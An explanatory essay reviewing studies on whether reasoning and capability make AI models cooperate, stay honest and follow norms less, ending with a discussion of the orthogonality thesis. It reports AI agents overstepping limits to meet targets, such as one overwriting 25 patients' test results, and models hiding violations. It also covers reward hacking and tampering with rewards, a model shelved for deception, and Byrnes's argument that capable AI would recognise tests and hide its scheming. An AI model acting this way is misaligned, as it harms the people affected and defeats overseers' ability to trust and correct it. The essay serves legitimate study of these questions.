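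Two of the models played both with and without reasoning, and their cooperation rates barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with reasoning and 28.5% without it. Claude Haiku 4.5's two rates differed by half a percentage point.

The design of the game can matter far more than whether the model reasons first. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas but only 8.3% of the time in Affonso's games, so it has no consistent level of cooperation that reasoning could lower. Li and Shirado described the cooperative option as giving points to a partner. Affonso labelled the options with meaningless letters and told the models how many rounds they would play. The labels, the known number of rounds or the different payoffs might explain the gap.

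Models also tend towards extremes. Studies of people report cooperation rates of 20% to 50% in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), every model either cooperated far more than that or did not cooperate at all.

The most recent comparison, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), tested models in 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated 57%, 54% and 52% of the time. Older models without reasoning ranged from 43% (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5). So the newer models were no less cooperative overall, but they cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and only 18% with exploitative ones.

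De Melo and colleagues also used a control game in which cooperating was the best choice for each player, whatever the other did. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the reasoning models always did. Because the older models often defected even when they had nothing to gain by it, their choices were a poor guide to how much weight they gave to cooperation.

This comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two generations of models also differ in size and training. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but didn't ask this of the older models in the main runs.

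### Advice about honesty

Games with points cover only a small part of what people mean by norms. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) studies honesty instead. In one of its dilemmas, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. Correcting the manager will cost the person a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. The model has to recommend either giving the teammate credit or accepting the praise.

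The study compared models' immediate recommendations with those they made after reasoning for up to 64 sentences. Six models from three families favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately, and tended to favour it less strongly as honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect. Gemini 3 Flash also recommended honesty more often after reasoning, though the amount of reasoning made little difference. By contrast, people in Capraro's experiments were more honest under time pressure.

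Yuan and colleagues doubt that reasoning makes models more honest only by helping them find good arguments for honesty. They cut off the written reasoning of one model, Gemma 3 27B, just before the decision and asked another model to guess the decision. The guesses were right for about 97% of the passages that led to an honest recommendation, but only about 53% of those that led to a deceptive one, a rate they describe as no better than chance.

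From the reasoning, the model predicted deception in 53% of the deceptive cases and only 3% of the honest ones, whereas a coin toss would predict it in half of each. The sample contained equal numbers of honest and deceptive cases, so about 95% of the model's predictions of deception were right (53 out of every 56). Still, about half of the deceptive recommendations could not be predicted from the reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues note often reads like a balanced list of pros and cons. In a separate test, they kept the first 1,000 words of each passage, which sometimes included the decision, and the guesses were right for 70% to 81% of the deceptive cases, depending on the model.

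### The stability account

Yuan and colleagues propose that honest answers are more stable than deceptive ones. While a model writes, its internal activity is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with very many dimensions. The model will recommend honesty when the point is in some regions of this space and deception when it is in others. Suppose the honest region is large and the deceptive ones are small islands. Each sentence of reasoning moves the point a little, so it will soon leave an island but will probably stay in the large region. The model would then tend to end up recommending honesty even if none of its sentences contained a persuasive argument.

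To test this, the researchers reworded the dilemmas, asked the models to answer again, and added random noise to their internal activity. All three turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If a model recommended honesty at random 80% of the time, whatever the dilemma, asking it again would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers but only 20% of its honest ones, even without islands. But its overall rate of honesty would stay at 80%, whereas reasoning raised the rate in the real models.

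Two further tests address the account more directly. In the first, the researchers asked the model for an answer after each sentence of reasoning. Runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones, even when the model finally chose deception. In the second, they took pairs of internal states that led to the same answer and moved step by step from one to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, 31 of 192 paths between deceptive states passed through a point where the model no longer favoured that answer, compared with none of the 192 paths between honest states. But in a small Qwen model, neither kind of path passed through such a point until the researchers added noise, and then the difference was modest.

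If the account is right, reasoning mostly strengthens a tendency the model already has. The account does not explain where that tendency comes from. Yuan and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may make deception less stable, but they have not tested this.

Recommending deception is not always a sign of indifference either. In one scenario, a babysitter gives a chicken sandwich to the hungry child of strict vegetarians, and the parents find the wrapper. The babysitter can either tell the truth or claim to have eaten the sandwich. Gemma recommended the lie, mainly to protect the child from the parents' anger, though it also mentioned the babysitter's income. It had called lying a serious ethical violation, so it gave the norm some weight but let other considerations override it.

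### Verdicts on moral scenarios

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) reports a broader test of five models on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos and disputes about autonomous weapons. Each model answered with its reasoning mode off and on. Switching it on changed the yes-or-no verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The ethical theory the models named in support of their verdict changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

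Some of these changes are probably noise. Madur asked each question three times in each mode, and a model's three verdicts within a single mode disagreed in up to 7 of the 100 scenarios. The percentages also do not show whether the new verdicts were stricter or more lenient.

The small changes may also reflect how little some of the models reasoned. Claude's verdicts may have stayed the same because its reasoning averaged only 33 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 2,639 for Qwen. Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a little reasoning. No panel of ethicists checked the scenarios Madur wrote, and many resemble textbook cases that were almost certainly in the models' training data.

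Reasoning seemed to help models treat like cases alike. Madur presented ten cases in three versions each, changing details such as a person's nationality, race or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts in three of the ten cases without reasoning and in one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 each went from two to one, and no model became less consistent. These numbers are tiny, but they don't fit the idea that reasoning makes models careless about fairness.

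### Why the results differ

The instructions for a public goods game contain little except payoffs, so a model's written reasoning about them will soon show that keeping the points always earns 50 more. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played prisoner's dilemmas after learning how similar they were to the other player, and higher reasoning effort brought their choices closer to the predictions of a formal payoff model. A dilemma about a teammate's stolen credit, by contrast, raises questions of trust and fairness. Gemma's reasoning about the babysitter covered both, as well as the parents' values and the child's distress.

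The content of a model's reasoning can matter more than whether it reasons at all. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play repeated games for up to 500 rounds. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation declined when the models could see more of the past. The decline was often smaller when the models did not write out their reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning contributed to it. They then trained one of the models, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in a public goods game. With the longest memory, its cooperation rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points in all four games, including three it had not trained on. Nearly all of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

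Reasoning models from different developers also reason about different things. The agents in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) could help one another without losing anything themselves. OpenAI's o3 wrote about withholding help or using it as leverage in 39.3% of its private thoughts, once calling a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Bargaining was a worse strategy for o3 in this setting than helping unconditionally.

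Another difference is that Yuan and Madur studied what models say someone should do, which Heyes calls commentary, while the games measure compliance and enforcement. People often give better advice than they follow, and models may too. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture what a model would do itself. But a model has no use for the points in a game, so its choices may be little more than answers to a puzzle.

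Researchers could separate these explanations by having a model play a public goods game and also advise a human player in the same game. If reasoning lowered cooperation in both roles, the payoffs would be the likely cause. If it lowered cooperation only when the model played, the likely cause would be the difference between giving advice and acting.

### Does defecting in a single game break a norm?

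Li and Shirado treat contributing as a norm and punishing free-riders as a way of enforcing it. But they tell the model that preferable strategies, trust and future interaction are all uncertain, and nobody has promised to contribute or asked anyone else to. According to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites, people cooperate only about 37% of the time in one-off prisoner's dilemmas. Common behaviour can still be wrong, but it is hard to claim that players expect each other to cooperate when most of them defect. Norms sometimes even forbid cooperation. For example, competition law punishes companies for agreeing to keep their prices high, which is cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

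The dictator game is more revealing because giving points away cannot benefit the giver, so a model that only maximized its own points would give nothing. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed or cooperated in the other two games, but it gave away 28 of its 100 points on average, and o1 gave away 42. People typically give 20 to 30. These models may therefore give some weight to sharing but defect in the other games because they predict that the other players will defect. Some people seem to do the same.

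Communication can also change what the players expect. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), leading reasoning models did not cooperate at all in a repeated public goods game with punishment, but cooperated fully once they could exchange messages. The models may have been responding to a norm about promises, since a player that says it will contribute and then keeps its points has broken its word. The messages may also simply have made it easier to coordinate on a plan that benefited everyone.

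The last round of a long game is a better test of whether a model breaks a norm, because its partner can no longer retaliate. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the twentieth and last round, which earned it seven points instead of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the same position, and Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. All three are reasoning models, so reasoning does not by itself lead a model to defect against a generous partner.

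Even GPT-5.2's choice does not show that it is indifferent to norms, because it may have treated the exercise as a game in which exploiting the last round is fair play, like bluffing in poker. To rule that out, researchers would need to have the players agree to cooperate until the end and check that the model understands the agreement. They could then test whether it breaks the agreement more often when it reasons first.

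## Do more capable AI models follow norms less?

The evidence shows no steady trend of larger and newer models, which can solve harder problems, following norms less than smaller and older ones. We would expect such a trend if the everyday belief that strong reasoners care less about norms were true, and switching a model's reasoning on and off tests only part of that belief. Larger models' moral judgments tend to be closer to people's, while their conduct varies greatly between developers and depends on what their training rewarded.

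### Moral judgments and model size

In the Moral Machine, an online experiment, people chose whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on such dilemmas, ranging in size from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

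Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as a person's age or whether they were crossing legally, affected whom a model spared. The nine results place each model at a point in a nine-dimensional space, and people's average choices give another point. The distance between the two, D, shows how far the model's choices are from people's. It fell with model size, S, roughly as

D ∝ S^(−0.10).

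Making a model ten times larger therefore multiplies the distance by 10^(−0.10), or about 0.79, a reduction of 21%. Halving the distance requires a model a thousand times larger. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models. Reasoning models were also closer to people than other models were, especially among smaller models.

This is the opposite of what the everyday belief predicts, but agreeing with the average person is not the same as following norms. People in the original experiment tended to spare those of higher social status. A model that treated an executive and a homeless person alike would agree less with the participants on that factor, though many people would call the model fairer.

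A model that answers a question correctly may still change its answer under pressure. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then asked them again with a claim that experts or most people favoured one answer. They counted how often a misleading claim made a model abandon a correct answer. They measured capability by accuracy on the factual questions.

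More capable models were better at resisting misleading factual claims, but not at resisting pressure on moral questions. The rank correlation (which uses only the order of the scores) between models' capability and how often they gave in was −0.78 on factual questions and +0.03 on moral ones. Under strong pressure, GPT-4o gave up 13% of its correct moral answers, about the same as the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B (12%), while GPT-4o-mini gave up 68%.

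With only nine models, the true correlation for moral questions could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.7. The models' moral answers also matched the answer key only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, which is what guessing would achieve, and it is sensible to abandon a guess when told that experts disagree. Kim and Flanigan found that models yielded to pressure more often on moral than on factual questions even when they had been very confident, so guessing may not be the whole explanation. But these are older models, and the correlation is too uncertain to show that capability makes no difference to how firmly models hold their moral answers.

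### Fluent explanations and the choices behind them

Stronger models also explain their moral judgments well, which can make them seem more principled than they are. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six moral dilemmas. They had another model sort the explanations into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment (stage 1) through upholding law and order (stage 4) to abstract principles such as universal rights (stages 5 and 6).

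About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4, and about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. Stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% of the models' explanations. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but even the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to use the language of moral philosophy, whether or not they reason that way.

Most models gave explanations that broadly matched their choices. But some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave a high-stage explanation for a choice that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in two large reasoning models, so it does not seem to grow with capability.

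The mismatch is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not choices. In the Heinz dilemma, for example, a person at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug. Even so, an eloquent explanation is poor evidence of how a model will act, so researchers have to watch models work to learn how they behave.

### Conduct from one generation to the next

Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models tasks in which they could reach a target only by breaking a rule. In one, the model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. The other 25 had a test result of 10.5, just above the limit of 10. One model decided that these results were probably typing errors and overwrote all 25.

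Across 40 such scenarios, each with two versions of the instructions, the 12 current models broke rules in 0% to 62.8% of runs. Li and colleagues also tested earlier models from nine of the product families. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model deliberately broke a rule, as judged by a panel of other models.

| Model family | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Grok (4.1, 4.20) | 40.0 | 62.8 |
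| GPT (5.1, 5.5) | 6.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen, smaller models | 39.2 | 43.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| Claude Opus (4.5, 4.7) | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM (4.6, 5.1) | 30.4 | 25.0 |
| MiniMax (M2, M2.7) | 42.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen, larger models | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemini Pro (3.0, 3.1) | 55.6 | 43.8 |

The rate rose in four families and fell in five. Only the increases for Grok and GPT were too large to attribute to chance. Capability alone is a poor predictor of rule-breaking. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 are both capable models, but Claude never broke a rule and Grok did in most runs.

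These scenarios come closer than most tests to measuring indifference to norms, because the instructions state the rules and the models can follow them. Li and colleagues later showed the models records of their own runs and asked them to judge what they had done. In 247 of the 298 runs in which a model broke a rule (83%), the same model called its own conduct unethical. A model that recognises a violation afterwards may not have considered the rule while it was working, but ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain most of these cases.

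The models also gave the rules some weight, and more in some settings than in others. In two scenarios, they had to report whether experimental results passed a statistical test. They cheated in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in only 4.5% when applying to renew a government research grant.

Greater capability may also change how models break rules. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) measured misconduct in ten model versions and found rates from 22% to 98%. It reports that when the task required models to serve someone's interests, some high-performing ones favoured roundabout methods that hid the violation.

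Developers run such tests before they release a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. The newer model clearly behaved worse than its developer would accept, but this does not show that greater capability was the cause. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

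### Why safety training confounds the comparison

Developers train nearly all public models to refuse harmful requests, tell the truth and respect limits. This safety training, like capability, differs between companies and changes from one generation to the next, so comparing models can confuse the effects of the two. Suppose greater capability alone made a newer model break rules in 10 more runs out of 100, while better safety training prevented violations in 15 runs. The newer model would break rules in 5 fewer runs, and capability would seem to have improved its conduct. If the developer had cut back on safety training instead, the newer model could behave worse even if capability had no effect.

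Release decisions also distort the comparison. If companies hold back models that do badly in alignment tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, then comparing public models leaves out some of the worst behaviour. The strongest public models could look well behaved partly because companies didn't release the ones that behaved worse.

The tests can mislead too. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that most safety benchmarks mainly measure capability, a problem they call "safetywashing". A stronger model may score better on a test of ethics because it understands the questions better.

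Researchers could separate the effect of model size from that of safety training by testing models of different sizes before any safety training, or after identical safety training. The first is difficult because models that developers haven't trained to follow instructions often give unreliable answers, so Takemoto mostly used models that already had this training. Takemoto also adjusted for model family and release date, which removes some of the differences in training but not all.

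### Consistent errors and scattered errors

A count of violations also leaves out whether they form a pattern. A model that breaks rules because it is pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same direction each time, while a confused model will go wrong in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by splitting a model's error into two parts:

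error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose three AI assistants handle refunds for customers who are each owed £10.

| Assistant | Refunds | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always £6 | £6 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| B | Half £6, half £14 | £10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |
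| C | Half £6, half £10 | £8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |

Assistant A always refunds £6, so it behaves as if it had a goal of its own, such as saving the company money. Assistant B makes errors of the same size but favours nobody. Assistant C makes smaller errors than A, but a larger share of its error comes from scatter. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence", and it can rise even as a model improves.

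Hägele and colleagues tested models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually asking each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from scatter across repeated attempts. In the Qwen3 family, scatter made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy questions, but its share tended to rise with model size on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

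If the researchers are right, some of what looks like disregard for norms in capable models is inconsistency. But their measure does not separate wrong goals from wrong beliefs. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias but no hidden aim. Most of the tasks also had a clear correct answer, and the researchers believe none of them significantly rewarded the wrong thing.

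An AI model can err consistently because it fails to do what its training rewarded, or because its training rewarded something its developer did not want. Greater capability should reduce the first kind of error, as well as random errors. It would not reduce the second kind, so a very capable model trained on the wrong target would pursue that target reliably.

### What training rewards

Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Reward hacking is earning that score in a way the developers didn't intend. For example, a model asked to repair a program until it passes its tests might delete the tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that reward hacking is a structural result of training capable models on imperfect measures of what people want.

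In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) tested whether larger models exploit such flaws more. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half the users gave high ratings to advice that would harm them in the long run. In one example, a 23-year-old fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and the chatbot replies, "I think you'd be a fool not to try".

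The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated users who rewarded bad advice than it treated other users. When the chatbot played a therapist, larger models exploited these users less (ρ = −0.84). Larger models exploited them more when the chatbot gave advice as a general assistant (ρ = 0.81) or discussed politics (ρ = 0.72).

Further experiments traced the reversal to features of the settings, including the chatbot's role and how explicitly the instructions described the user. The therapist's instructions stated that a user was insecure and easily persuaded. In the other settings, the model had to infer from the user's writing style what kind of reply would please them. Larger models may be better at this. The models were small by current standards and the users were simulated, but the experiment shows that the same increase in size can improve or worsen a model's conduct,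 depending on the setting.

A model that learns one kind of cheating might go on to other misconduct, as happened in two studies that Eshuijs and colleagues describe. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on easily discovered forms of reward hacking, and some went on to tamper with their own rewards without being trained to. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking on the kind of tasks a developer uses to train its products led to misconduct in safety tests and realistic work. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that reward hacking generalises widely.

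The spread does not seem inevitable. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced it with more varied safety training and with "inoculation prompting", or telling the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. If permission to use a shortcut makes wider misconduct less likely, a habit of breaking rules may be spreading rather than the shortcut itself. However, both studies used companies' private models and gave few training details, so outsiders cannot easily check how far the results apply elsewhere.

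### Byrnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks these problems will become much worse. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will be callous and deceptive unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes begins with what such a system could do, like running innovative companies for years or inventing new sciences. Random actions would almost never achieve these things, so something must explain how the system finds actions that do. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. The system may imitate people who already know what to do, or it may have preferences about the future and search for actions that fulfil them.

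A model that learns by imitating people is not ruthless by default, because most of the people it imitates aren't. Byrnes thinks today's language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. Search, by contrast, selects whatever works, so an AI that searches for ways to satisfy the rule "it's bad to lie" may end up following the rule "it's bad to get caught lying".

Byrnes then argues that imitation cannot take AI far beyond what people already know. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then checking whether they have built new sciences, as humanity did. To pass this test, they would have to develop whole fields that build on one another, without human help. Solving open problems, as AI systems now do in mathematics, would not be enough. Byrnes believes that only search could achieve this, and that search would also make AI ruthless.

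People also search for ways to get what they want, and most of them are not ruthless. In another essay, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien*, Byrnes attributes this to what he calls Approval Reward. People feel good when others approve of them, or even when they imagine that approval, so they take pride in following norms when nobody is watching. He doubts that rewarding a robot whenever it follows a rule would have the same effect, because the robot would learn to want people to notice it following rules.

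Byrnes's argument differs from the everyday belief that intelligence weakens moral concern. It is about how a system gets its abilities, so two equally capable systems could differ greatly in ruthlessness. The weakest step may be the claim that search is ruthless by default. In the therapist setting that Eshuijs and colleagues studied, larger models earned high ratings with less harmful advice, so reward-driven training does not always favour the harmful route. But those models had first learned from human text, and their reward-driven training was brief.

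### Replies to Byrnes

Several commenters on the essay rejected the choice between imitation and ruthless search. One pointed out that a model might imitate the way people invent things, including the social instincts that restrain them. Byrnes replied that language models can imitate someone who knows a subject, but cannot imitate the process of learning in a way that carries over to a field nobody has invented yet. To keep learning there, a model would need some measure of success to tell good ideas from bad ones. He thinks pursuing this measure would gradually dilute what the model had learned from people.

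Another commenter suggested repeating character training, which teaches a model to be honest and considerate, throughout this process, and thought it more than 50% likely that this would produce "nice AIs". Byrnes objected that character training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually are. He argued that there is less reason to expect it to work as a model drifts further from human writing. Developers could instead have a fixed AI judge score the model's character, but he expects that a powerful learner would find ways to fool the judge.

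A third objection was that pretending to care is difficult. A person who exploited friends whenever they could get away with it would probably have few close friends, and AI developers can watch their systems far more closely than friends watch one another. Byrnes thinks that lying tires most people because it troubles them, and that it would not trouble a ruthless AI. He also expects a capable AI to recognise when it is being tested. If developers found signs of scheming inside a model and trained against them, the model might learn to hide its thoughts.

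One commenter complained that Byrnes was reasoning about a hypothetical system he had defined himself. But Byrnes has described results that would count against his view. He says he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company trained a model entirely by reward, without first training it on human text, and the model turned out not to be ruthless. The models that Takemoto, Li and Eshuijs tested can't show whether he is right, because all of them learned from human text first.

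## Does evidence about people show that intelligence and values are independent?

Evidence about people can't settle whether intelligence and values are independent in AI, but it does rule out some simple views. One difficulty is that people use "orthogonality thesis" for three different claims, and a finding that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

### Three readings of the orthogonality thesis

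Bostrom claims only that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, which could be as odd as counting the grains of sand on an island. He allows a few exceptions, since a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

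In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't about the agent's own intelligence and isn't too complex to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to describe. His main argument is that denying this has very odd consequences. If no capable agent could have some goal G, a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would have to fail, even with a million years and huge resources. It would also be impossible to build a superintelligent AI that accurately answered questions, because a less capable system with goal G could ask it which action would best achieve G and then take that action.

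Other people read the thesis as a claim that intelligence and values are independent among the minds that actually exist. The word "orthogonal" encourages this reading, because people who work with statistics often take it to mean "uncorrelated". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, reports a small poll in which 14 of 16 people thought the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. With different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. The post argues that Bostrom and Armstrong support only the possibility claim, which seems right. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human values, so he doesn't expect every combination to be equally common.

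The remaining reading of the thesis is a warning that AI will not acquire good values by default as it improves. Whether that is true depends on how developers train AI. *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, treats this question as separate from the thesis. Any training method makes some preferences easier to instil than others, and we can't infer which from the thesis. The accompanying book, about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argues separately that current methods tend to instil strange preferences that nobody intended.

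### What human evidence can show about each

One highly intelligent, callous person is enough to refute the idea that high intelligence guarantees good values. Armstrong names several from the history of science, including Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological weapons programme during the Second World War, and Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed people with home-made bombs. The near-zero correlation between psychopathy and intelligence also suggests that callous people are about as common among the highly intelligent as among everyone else. This evidence only partly supports the possibility claim, because it shows that callousness is compatible with human levels of intelligence but leaves open whether a mind far more intelligent than any person could devote itself to paperclips.

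A correlation between intelligence and good values would not refute the possibility claim. If intelligence and kindness both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.3, about 40 in every 100 people of above-average intelligence would still be less kind than average. At a correlation of 0.9, about 14 would be. A negative correlation wouldn't refute the claim either, since many people would still be both clever and kind.

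Correlations bear directly on whether intelligence and values are independent in people. Swedish men with higher test scores had far fewer convictions for violence, so intelligence is not independent of that kind of conduct. It is less clear whether intelligence is independent of values, because it was almost unrelated to agreeableness in the pooled studies. This evidence covers only people, and other kinds of minds may differ.

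This evidence doesn't settle what values AI will have by default. If clever people are kinder, something in human life makes them so, and AI training may not include it. Even if they aren't, developers may still find a reliable way to train AI to be kind. The most important evidence on this question comes from training AI systems and observing what they do.

### The dispute about rockets

On LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, someone asked whether the orthogonality thesis is at least approximately true of humans. Several people answered from personal experience, including a parent who had noticed that children in a programme for gifted pupils were nicer to one another than other children were. Another participant replied that schools may have trouble telling able children from obedient ones, so some of the "gifted" children may have been chosen for their good behaviour.

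In the sharpest exchange, one participant pointed out that people with higher IQs tend to be less violent and less antisocial, and complained that those who worry about AI had not engaged enough with this research. Another replied that large rockets such as the Saturn V blow up less often than the small ones new companies build, but that nobody would conclude from this that a hastily built rocket a hundred times larger than a Saturn V would be safe.

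The first participant answered that larger rockets are safer because they cost more to lose, so their builders test them more. There is no similar explanation for clever people, since nobody tests their brains more carefully. The participant argued that if intelligence and values are unrelated in AI, someone should explain why they seem to be related in humans.

This demand is reasonable, and it helps both sides. Whether the link between intelligence and values in people carries over to AI depends on what causes it. In the rocket example, the link between size and safety comes from testing, so it would disappear if builders stopped testing large rockets. If the human link has a similar outside cause, it may disappear in machines too.

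### A common cause

Here is how an outside cause could produce a link. Suppose a good upbringing (U) improves both intelligence (I) and norm-keeping (N), and that nothing else connects the two. With all three scores scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, let

I = 0.5U + e₁ and N = 0.5U + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ stand for all the other influences on each score and are unrelated to upbringing and to each other. Upbringing then correlates at 0.5 with intelligence and at 0.5 with norm-keeping, and

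r(I, N) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

If the scores follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will be the better norm-keeper about 58 times in 100. But intelligence has no effect on norm-keeping in this example, so making someone better at puzzles would not make them more honest. Among people with exactly the same upbringing, the correlation would be zero. It would also be zero among machines, which had no upbringing, unless something else linked intelligence to norm-keeping, such as differences in safety training.

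A common cause probably explains part of the link between test scores and violent crime in people, since the link was about half as strong when Frisell and colleagues compared brothers. Some of what remains may be a direct effect, because intelligent people may be better at foreseeing what will happen if they hit someone. A capable AI would have foresight too, but foresight only discourages violence in someone who minds the consequences, such as a prison sentence or a friend's broken jaw. It would not discourage an AI that minded neither.

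People are also very similar to one another compared with all the minds that could exist. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different but whose brains were nearly identical in structure. Armstrong stresses that human motives vary widely, from those of saints to those of serial killers. Both can be right, since a range that looks enormous to us may be a small part of what is possible. A trend among people is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of minds.

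Our common origin in evolution could support either side, as *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out. Minds that arise in some other way may lack the social feelings that evolution gave us. Or perhaps only evolution, or something that closely copies it, can produce high intelligence, in which case other highly intelligent minds would have those feelings too. Today's language models did not evolve, but they learned from the writing of people who did, so they may have picked up some of the human links between intelligence and values. Byrnes expects these links to fade once AI relies less on imitation.

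### Could reason make a mind moral?

The link between intelligence and values in people would matter much more if reason itself led to morality. Moral realists think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Some also think that a good enough reasoner would discover these truths and be motivated by them.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom discusses, makes this idea attractive. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. His plans may serve this preference perfectly, but Parfit calls the preference itself irrational. If the man reasoned better, he might see that the day of the week makes no difference. Perhaps a superintelligent AI would similarly see that paperclips are not worth more than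 people.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, writes that this argument works only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that all three conditions hold, but accepts that if they did, most of his own case for orthogonality would fail.

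Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. In the survey, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments motivate the people who make them. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The real share is probably smaller because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

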